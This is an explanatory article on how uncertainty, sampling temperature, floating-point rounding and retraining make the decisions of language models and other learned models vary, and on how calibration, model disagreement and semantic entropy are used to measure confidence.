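# Model uncertainty and randomness in the decisions of learned models

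## Uncertainty, randomness and confidence in a model's decisions

A learned model is a computer system that acquires its behaviour from training on examples, rather than from rules that someone wrote down. The best-known learned models today are large language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate routine then picks one, usually with the help of random numbers. The same assistant may therefore give two different answers to the same question, including when the answer is a decision, such as whether to grant a refund.

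Uncertainty is how far a model's information leaves open which answer is right or which option is better. Decision variability, or the randomness of decisions, is how often the decision changes when someone runs the same question again. The two are easy to confuse because uncertainty can't be observed directly, and it is tempting to infer it from the number of changed decisions, which anyone can count.

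In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The prompt requested the day and month only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. It seems natural to conclude that the answers varied because the model had not learned the date. If that held in general, repeating a question a few times would be an easy way to test whether a model has learned the answer.

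In a less clear-cut case from the same paper, the model was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The correct answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to find it. Whether variability rises with uncertainty depends first on how a model turns scores into a choice.

### From scores to a choice

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps. The model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers. It also holds a learned list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives each token a raw score, $z_i$. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

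$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. At temperature $T=1$, the probabilities are those the model learned in training. A higher temperature makes them more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. The decoder draws one token from these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates with top-k or top-p settings, adds it to the text, and then repeats the process.

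When a model chooses between two options by sampling from a softmax at temperature 1, the gap between their scores determines the probability of each. If the leading option has probability $p$, two independent draws disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is about 48% for a gap of 0.4 and 3.5% for a gap of 4.

| Score gap | Split at T = 1 | Two draws disagree | Split at T = 2 | Two draws disagree | Two draws disagree at T = 0 |
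|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60/40 | 48% | 55/45 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 98/2 | 3.5% | 88/12 | 21% | 0% |

At $T=1$, the close decision flips about fourteen times as often as the clear one. Variability does rise with uncertainty when the temperature is fixed and the scores reflect the information available to the model. But doubling the temperature multiplies the disagreement on the clear decision by six and barely changes it on the close one, even though the scores are unchanged. A disagreement rate of 21% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

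With more than two options, the chance of disagreement is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates would give three different birthdays in three attempts about 99 times in 100. This is consistent with the three different birthdays Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3, but three draws are far too few to show that the model's distribution was close to even.

The formula does not work at $T=0$ because it would divide by zero, so by convention the setting means greedy decoding, in which the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. Both disagreement rates in the example drop to zero, and the 60/40 decision looks as firm as the 98/2 one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the point that when researchers use language models as annotators, greedy decoding hides the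 variation that sampling would reveal but does not reduce the model's uncertainty. An organisation that sets the temperature to zero so that its system treats like cases alike gets repeatability, but loses the variation between runs that could show which decisions are uncertain.

Users no longer have that choice with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that the temperature, top-p and top-k settings disappeared with Claude Opus 4.7, and that it ignores them if a user sends them. A user who sets the temperature to zero there may wrongly believe that this turned off the randomness. LiteLLM, which makes similar software, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Anthropic also rejects requests to switch off that model's reasoning, the text it writes before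 it answers.

OpenAI also rejects a temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra, according to LiteLLM's warning to users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists levels of reasoning effort from low to max, with no way to turn reasoning off. A user's table in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists the earlier GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when reasoning effort is "none", though reasoning models generally take no sampling settings. OpenAI chooses the temperature for these models, so a count of disagreements reflects both the model and OpenAI's setting.

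### Putting a number on it

Researchers summarise a distribution like the ones above in two common ways. The margin is the gap between the first and second choice, in score or in probability: 20 percentage points for the 60/40 decision, 96 for the 98/2 decision. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. It is 0.97 bits for the 60/40 decision, 0.13 bits for the 98/2 decision and about 8.5 bits for an even spread over 365 dates. The margin depends only on the top two options, while entropy depends on all of them, so the two measures can disagree. For example, a model that gives one date 30% and spreads the rest thinly over the calendar has a large margin and high entropy.

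Confidence is a single number that represents the chance that a decision is correct. There are three ways to obtain it. The most direct is output probability, the probability that the model assigned to its answer, multiplied across tokens if the answer has several. This requires an interface that returns the probabilities. Agreement across samples requires only repeated access to the model. It is the share of answers that match the most common one when the same question is asked, for example, ten times. Verbal confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.

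These readings measure different things. When the model directly gives a one-token answer, agreement is an estimate of output probability. With ten draws the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points on the 60/40 decision. Agreement also depends on the temperature, and at $T=0$ it is 100% however uncertain the model is. Longer answers can express the same decision in different outputs, such as "15-06" and "15 June". Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. The model generates a statement of verbal confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", token by token like any other text. Nothing in the softmax ties that 90 to the probability of the answer, so the two match only if training has made them match.

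Confidence estimates can be judged by two criteria, which people often confuse. The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and frequency of success. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the decisions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of decisions. Suppose a model makes 50 decisions at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then makes 50 more at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 5 points.

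Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct decisions above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every decision and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Suppose another model is right half the time, and assigns 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, since a cut-off at 97% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but its expected calibration error is 48 points. Discrimination is enough for choosing which answers a human should check, but deciding how much to stake on an answer requires calibration.

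Calibration is also a weaker property than the word suggests. Kalai and colleagues define a simple version for a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. They take all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain threshold probability, and compare the set's total probability under the model with its total probability in the training text. The difference, $\delta$, is the miscalibration. A model that rates every possible statement equally likely has $\delta = 0$, even though it has learned nothing from the text.

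They then prove a lower bound on how often a base model produces errors:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The misclassification rate is how often the model is wrong when it is used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, no classifier can tell the right date from the wrong ones, so the misclassification rate is high. Only $\delta$ could then keep errors down, and it is small for a well-calibrated base model, so such a model must produce false birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training does make $\delta$ small. By their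 analysis, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound applies to base models. An assistant with further training can decline to answer, though DeepSeek-V3 guessed three times despite explicit permission to decline.

### Not knowing, and questions that have no single answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary for general readers, compares arbitrary facts to pet photos labelled with each pet's birthday. No algorithm can learn to predict the birthdays from the photos, however well it tells cats from dogs, but they could be looked up in the pets' papers. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for a die, is inherent in the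 question. For example, no amount of training will enable a model to predict how a fair coin will land tomorrow. Uncertainty about questions that are ambiguous or have several good answers is usually called aleatoric too, although the user can sometimes resolve it by clarifying the question.

A language model's output probabilities don't separate randomness in the data from the model's own uncertainty. Training pushes the model to match how often each continuation follows a given text. A continuation can have a probability of 50% because it follows the text half the time, or because the model cannot tell apart two cases that have different continuations.

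Suppose someone trains ten models on ten different samples of text and asks each about a coin toss and about an obscure date for which there are two candidates. All ten give 50/50 for the coin. For the date, five give 95% to one candidate and five give 95% to the other, depending on which stray document each saw in training. Averaging the ten models' answers gives 50/50 on both questions, with an entropy of 1 bit. But the average entropy of the individual models' answers is 1 bit for the coin and only 0.29 bits for the date. The remaining 0.71 bits for the date come from disagreement between the models, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

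A user normally has only one model and so cannot make the comparison. If that model is one of the ten, it will give the same date in about 90% of runs, even though the date is based on nothing better than a stray document. Low variability in a single model is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and high variability may mean only that the question was open.

### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the best-known reason why a repeated question gets a different answer, and in principle the easiest to control. A decoder gets its random numbers from a deterministic program that starts from a value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run with the same model, text, seed and numerical environment will repeat exactly. In practice, the conditions other than the seed are hard to keep constant. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, name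 three further causes of variation: companies update models without announcing it, computers round off the results of long sums, and some models route each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. All three remain at $T=0$, and *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* proposes expressing the remaining randomness as an effective temperature above zero.

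The wording of a question can also change a model's decision, and two users seldom phrase a question identically. The random seed used in training also has an effect, because it sets the model's initial state and the order of its training examples. A second training run with a different seed might have produced a model that decides differently, but a user who reruns the finished model never sees that variation. In models that reason before they answer, an early random choice can change the rest of the reasoning. Assistants that act through software tools amplify small differences further. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support system given the same message might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a human in a third.

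How much does each source contribute? *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, writes the total variance of a measured outcome as a sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{\text{tok}} + \sigma^2_{P} + \sigma^2_{M} + \sigma^2_{V,T} + \sigma^2_{\text{int}}$$

The terms stand for token sampling, prompt wording, choice of model, model version and time, and interactions among them. Repeating the same question averages out only the token sampling term.

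*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) estimated most of these terms with the cleanest design so far. The researchers gave 12 models 10 versions of a standard creativity task, thinking of uses for a plastic bottle, and ran every combination 100 times. They counted the ideas in each response and used an automated scorer to rate their originality.

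| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.07% | about 10.8% (remainder) |
| Repeating the same prompt on the same model | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Repeated sampling is one of several sources of variance, and its share triples when the same responses are scored for quantity instead of quality. For someone who always uses the same model, between-model variance drops out of the total, and repetition accounts for roughly 18% of the variance in originality and 69% of the variance in the number of ideas. The task is creative, so these percentages should not be applied to medical or legal decisions. Haase and colleagues also left every model at its provider's default settings, so differences in default temperature count as differences between models.

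Other decompositions are harder to interpret. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, using typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. They found that these changes account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. They ran each version once, so random changes in the model's answers count as effects of wording, and they call the figure an upper bound.

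In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) scored the sentiment of 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. The language of the question accounted for 26.49% of the variance, the brand, the provider and the prompt for between 1% and 2% each, and the residual for 69.35%. Żatuchin warns against treating the residual as the model's randomness, because it also contains every interaction that his statistical model left out. He also dropped his earlier results on repeated questions when he corrected the paper. Without the English answers, the language share falls to 5.07%, and the automated scorer may simply treat English differently.

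*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes 1.2% of the variance on reasoning tasks to pure repeat effects when comparing reasoning strategies, and 0.6% when comparing models. These small shares may understate how much answers change between runs, because a repeat effect in this analysis appears to mean that a whole run went better or worse than another. If one question flips from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the run's average stays the same, and both flips count toward the quarter of the variance that no factor explains.

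Random variation in a model's judgements can nearly vanish from an average and still matter to a person whose case is decided once. In Messing's work on safety testing, three language models judged whether each of 141 answers was safe. The answers came from four models responding to 36 test requests, and Messing dropped three refusals to reach that total. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average over all the answers, and repeating the same judgement accounted for less than 0.5%. For a single answer, though, repetition was a large source of variation. Its effect on the average was small because random flips on many answers cancel out.

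## Why near-tied decisions flip under rounding and retraining

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same question, because the hardware may round the scores differently from one run to the next. A developer can remove that variation, though doing so has drawbacks. But the finished model is one of many that the same training procedure could have produced, and another might have given a different answer.

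### How the order of a sum changes a score

Computers store a limited number of digits for each value and round off the rest. Language models often run in a format called BF16, which uses 16 bits per value and keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. FP16 uses the same space but keeps slightly more digits. FP32 uses twice the space and keeps about seven.

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give 1.0043.

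Each of a language model's scores depends on very many such additions. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small units working in parallel, then combines their partial results. How it splits the sum depends on the size of the job. Companies process several users' requests together in a batch to save time, so the additions for the same question may happen in a different order when the server is busy. The order can also change with the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share the model.

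These differences aren't random in the strict sense. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences when they ran each text alone twice, only when they ran the same text in a batch with others. Users can't control who else is on the server, so the result looks random to them. Rounding doesn't make these differences inevitable, since the same operation gave identical results alone and in a batch on Apple's graphics software.

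### Why close decisions are the ones that flip

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 token choices by a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, run alone and in a batch of 32. In FP16, the top token changed 62 times. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. A gap of 0.05 is a probability split of about 51/49 if only those two tokens are considered.

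Close decisions flip because a small rounding error is enough to reverse a small margin. Larger errors don't explain the flips in the one model tested, where the errors were slightly smaller when the model was uncertain. Their typical size was also nearly the same whatever the batch size or the position in the text.

The errors depend on the number format. BF16 has so few digits that a change in the last one can shift probabilities by several percentage points. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which two runs of the same model on the same question diverge at one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead of "know" in the first run corresponds to a score gap of 0.125, which is a single rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32.

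| Format | Rounding step just above 1 | Flips in 32,640 token choices, 0.5B model (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, 7B reasoning model (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0078 | 320 | 9.15 points |
| FP16 | 0.00098 | 45 | 5.74 points |
| FP32 | 0.00000012 | 0 | 0 points |

The FP16 count in the table is 45 instead of 62 because it comes from a separate measurement.

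BF16 rounding can also flip decisions that are less close. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a version of the small model that they had fine-tuned on maths problems, half of the flips occurred at gaps of 0.125 (a 53/47 split) or less, but a few occurred at gaps as large as 0.5 (a 62/38 split). Rounding in BF16 can therefore occasionally flip a 60/40 decision, but the gap in a 98/2 decision, about 4, is far too large.

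So a flip at temperature zero is good evidence that two tokens were close. The absence of a flip is much weaker evidence that they were far apart, since only 4.4% of even the closest choices in the FP16 test flipped. Rerunning a question at temperature zero is therefore a poor way to look for uncertainty. The tokens that flip may also have little to do with the decision. A near-tie between "know" and "have" early in an answer doesn't mean the model is close to a different conclusion.

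### From one token to a different answer

After a flip, the model continues from a different text, so every later score changes by much more than a rounding error. The chance of at least one flip grows with the length of the answer. If 0.19% of token choices flip, as in the FP16 test, and flips are independent, a 100-token answer has a 17% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-token answer has an 85% chance. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so they are more likely to have a flip than models that answer directly.

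Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). When one of the models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ran in BF16, at least two configurations produced different text for more than 90% of the 500 maths problems in the MATH500 benchmark. In FP32, this happened for 2.2% of the problems.

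Texts that diverge can still end in the same answer. On MATH500, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the 12 configurations in BF16. Many of the diverging texts probably reached the same answer, although some answers may also have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, cancelling out in the average. On AIME'24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or almost three problems. The length of the model's output for the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought, had standard deviations of 1.7 points in accuracy on AIME'24 and about 200 tokens in output length.

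Rounding matters less once a model samples its tokens, since sampling already produces different texts. Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding still makes average scores less reproducible. On AIME'24 in BF16, with 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems, they found that the two reasoning models' average scores had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9 points. This spread is hard to attribute to rounding, because sampling noise alone can give such an average a standard error of up to 1.1 points, and one of the two models had a larger spread in FP32 than in BF16.

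### The price of repeatable decisions

The simplest remedy is to run the model in FP32, which takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It needed 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged. Another approach is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released software that does this, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that such methods roughly double the running time.

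A third method, MarginGate, uses the margin as a warning sign and repeats the calculation in a fixed order only when the top two scores are close. On Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, this restored identical outputs but required rechecking 18.56% of the steps. The saving depends on how rarely the model is close to a tie, so Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty asked whether training could make near-ties rarer. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

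$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\right)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the model's two highest scores, $m$ is the desired margin, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gap between these scores exceeds $m$. They measured rounding errors in the gap itself and set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of those errors. A margin equal to that percentile would already survive 99.9% of the errors, but in tests at several margins, the doubled value gave the best trade-off between reducing close decisions and limiting the harm to predictions in four of six models.

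The final version of the penalty widens the lead of the model's top token over its second, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version was meant to widen the correct token's lead over its best competitor, but it created new near-ties by raising correct tokens from third or seventh place until they were almost level with the leader.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested the method on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

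| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K | Ordinary fine-tuning | With margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose text changed in a batch of 32 | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Token flips | 197 | 128 |
| Problems solved | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The model became more repeatable but less accurate. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less, by as little as 1.3 points, but also prevented fewer flips. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical gap as before, 0.125. Training makes close decisions less common but doesn't eliminate them, and it doesn't change the size of the hardware's errors. A system like MarginGate would therefore need the same safety threshold but would have to recheck somewhat fewer steps.

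The improvement also didn't carry over to other tasks. A model trained on maths problems was no more stable on programming problems. Three of the eight models in the trade-off tests did not benefit at the predicted margin, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty could not identify why. They trained only models below about 0.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the much larger models that people use.

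Measuring the problem is error-prone because the result can depend on text length. More than half of the small model's score gaps changed when it ran in a batch at a text length of 256 tokens, but none changed at 512 tokens at any of the three batch sizes tested, because the GPU software happened to add the numbers in the same order. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

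### The models that training could have produced

With exact arithmetic and no sampling, a model always gives the same answer to the same question. The answer is still arbitrary if a slightly different training run would have reversed it. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where several models perform equally well overall but disagree about individual cases.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how retraining changes predictions on COMPAS, a dataset that researchers use to predict whether a person will commit another crime. Courts can use such predictions in bail decisions. The researchers trained 101 models by the same procedure, each on a random resample of the same training records, and compared their predictions for the same people. Most of the results below concern random forests, which combine the predictions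 of many simple decision trees. A trained random forest does no random sampling when it makes a prediction, so each model always gives the same prediction for the same person.

They measured self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. If $B_1$ of $B$ models predict a new crime and $B_0$ do not, it is

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is the chance that two different models agree. It is 1 when the models are unanimous and about 0.5 when they are evenly split. For about half of the people in the test data, it was below 0.7, which means the models split roughly 82/18 or more evenly.

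Cooper and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of the predictions were effectively coin flips. Cooper's 2024 dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, gives a figure of about 20% for random forests on the same data. For the people affected, the prediction depended on which records happened to be drawn for training. The share was almost the same each time Cooper repeated the experiment with new models and a new split of the data, and he calls these decisions "predictably and consistently arbitrary".

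Rerunning one of these models would not reveal the problem. The model's margin might indicate it, but not reliably. Rounding shifts a score slightly, so it can reverse only close decisions, whereas retraining can produce two models confident in opposite answers, as in the earlier example of the obscure date. Self-consistency depends only on final predictions, so the COMPAS results don't show how many of the coin flips were close decisions within each model.

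*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) trained 50 medical imaging models for each combination of five datasets and four network designs, 1,000 in total. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Their measured accuracy varied by up to 16% within a group, but only two of the 1,000 were statistically distinguishable from the best model in their group. Choosing the model with the best validation score was therefore close to choosing at random.

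The share of cases on which the 50 models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. These figures are not comparable with the 20% for COMPAS, because a patient counts as unstable here if even one of the 50 models differs from the rest. When only one differs, two randomly chosen models would disagree on that patient just 4% of the time.

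Larger networks reduced the instability only where they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases with a unanimous prediction rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, a larger network did not improve accuracy or stability much, but 5.2% of the cases switched between stable and unstable, so the upgrade still changed which patients got an arbitrary prediction.

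### Abstaining when the models disagree

Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should decline to predict when its models disagree too much. The system trains many models and outputs their majority vote only if self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen models agree, reaches a chosen threshold. With 101 models and a threshold of 0.75, at least 87 must give the same prediction. The remaining cases go to another decision process, such as a human reviewer.

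Single random forests were wrong 17% of the time on Old Adult, a census dataset used to predict income. With abstention, the error rate fell to 8% on the cases the system predicted, and would have been close to 40% on the cases it skipped. Disagreement between models was therefore a useful sign of uncertainty, since the models were more likely to be wrong where they disagreed.

The drawback is that the system would abstain for almost half of the people in COMPAS, who fall below the threshold of 0.75, and this may leave more cases than reviewers can handle. On Old Adult, it also abstained more often for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues reduced the abstentions by replacing each model with the majority vote of a group of models, but the error rate on Old Adult then rose from 8% to 14%. Voting within each group also hides the fact that the original models were nearly evenly split on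 some of the newly predicted cases.

Lockfisch and colleagues also recommend abstention, and report that it made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable. But they found that all 50 models gave some patients the same wrong diagnosis, so no threshold on agreement can catch these errors.

Agreement among language models has the same limit, since the models can agree and still be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They fine-tuned language models several times for classification tasks and used the results to decide which cases a human should review. Their score combines the margin of the models' joint prediction with a test of how much each model's prediction changes when its internal representation of the input is altered slightly. Using this score left substantially fewer errors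 unreviewed than checking a single model, but required moderately more reviews.

### When disagreement equals error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The two disagreed on new images about as often as a single classifier was wrong. This is surprising because two classifiers that are each wrong 30% of the time could disagree on none of the images, if they make exactly the same mistakes, or on as many as 60%, if they never make a mistake on the same image.

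The expected disagreement between two models equals the expected error of one if the group of models they come from is calibrated, meaning that the share of models voting for an answer matches how often that answer is right. This theorem is called the generalization disagreement equality.

For a yes-or-no question, the proof is short. It starts with all the cases in which a share $q$ of the models predict yes.

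1. Two randomly chosen models disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, by the same formula as for two draws from one model.
2. By the calibration assumption, yes is the right answer in a share $q$ of these cases. In those, a randomly chosen model is wrong if it predicts no, which has probability $1-q$. This contributes $q(1-q)$ to the error rate.
3. In the remaining share $1-q$, no is right, and a randomly chosen model is wrong with probability $q$. This contributes $(1-q)q$.
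4. The error rate is therefore also $2q(1-q)$. As this holds for every value of $q$, it holds for all the cases taken together.

If 70% of the models predict yes, two randomly chosen models disagree with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$, and a single randomly chosen model is wrong with the same probability. The majority vote would be wrong in only 30% of these cases, so it is more accurate than a single randomly chosen model. The theorem extends to questions with more than two answers. It also covers a single calibrated model that samples its answers, with two draws in place of two trained models.

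If the equality held, a hospital could estimate how often its model is wrong on new patients without knowing their diagnoses, by training a second model and counting how often the two disagree. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Jiang and colleagues measured an average error of 33.6% and a disagreement of 34.8% when the models differed in both training images and starting values. When the models differed only in the order of the training images, the error was 33.5% and the disagreement was 30.2%.

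Using disagreement to estimate error depends on the calibration assumption. Suppose that 90% of the models give the same answer to each of a set of yes-or-no questions, but this answer is right for only 70% of the questions. Two randomly chosen models disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$, while a single model is wrong with probability $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 34\%$. The hospital would therefore estimate its model's error rate at about half the true value.

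In general, if a share $q$ of the models give an answer that is right with probability $a$, the error exceeds the disagreement by

$$(q-a)(2q-1)$$

In this example, the first factor, the overconfidence of the vote, is 20 points, and the second, its lopsidedness, is 0.8. Their product is the 16-point gap between the 18% disagreement and the 34% error rate. The extreme case is the patients whom all 50 models misdiagnose ($q=1$ and $a=0$), who raise the error rate without adding to the disagreement.

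Jiang and colleagues prove that the difference between error and disagreement is at most a measure of the group's calibration error. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this doesn't help someone who has only unlabelled data, because checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. They also give a shorter proof, which makes the theorem look less surprising. Disagreement is the error rate one would expect if the truth followed the models' votes, so its equality with the actual error means that models with accurate confidence predict their own error rate correctly.

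Assuming that models calibrated on familiar data remain calibrated elsewhere would avoid the circularity, but this assumption weakens when models disagree more, which is when someone would want to use disagreement as a warning. Kirsch and Gal tested it with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even when the images came from CIFAR-10 itself. It was worse still on a related collection with images from another source.

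But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off while the calibration error kept growing, which the theorem doesn't explain. The formula for yes-or-no questions suggests a partial reason, although these images had ten possible labels. When the vote is nearly even, $2q-1$ is close to zero, so even bad calibration adds little to the gap. The same overconfidence widens the gap most when nearly all the models agree, and a system with abstention decides those cases without human review.

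## What the spread of sampled answers reveals

Training many copies of a large language model to see where they disagree is too expensive for most users. Sampling many answers from one model is much cheaper, and the share of samples that agree on an answer could serve as the model's confidence in it. How well this share matches the chance that the answer is right depends on how the samples are grouped, how the model was trained and whether it reasons before it answers.

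### Separating the answer from its wording

A language model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it uses each wording a third of the time, the entropy over its replies is 1.10 nats, even though they all give the same answer. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) A second model that replies with only a city name, chosen evenly from three, has the same entropy but is wrong most of the time.

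Probabilities of tokens or whole texts can't distinguish these two models, because they reflect both doubt about the answer and variation in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy to solve this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the journal version, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, in 2024. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation in three steps.

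1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer entails another, which means that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other. "It's Paris" entails "It's a French city", for example, but not the other way round, so these are different answers.
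3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of over the texts:

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p(C_k)\,\ln p(C_k)$$

Here $p(C_k)$ is the probability of group $k$. The simplest version uses the share of samples in each group, so it works even when a company reveals only its model's text. Suppose ten answers to a question about the capital of Australia split 7/2/1:

| Meaning | Samples | Share, $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
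|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 70% | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 2 | 20% | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 10% | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 100% | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, and the semantic confidence, which is the share of answers with the most common meaning, is 70%. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over exact texts would be 2.30 nats whether or not they named ten different cities.

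Semantic confidence is a probability, so researchers can test its calibration. They can use entropy values, such as 0.80 nats, only for discrimination, which means ranking questions by uncertainty.

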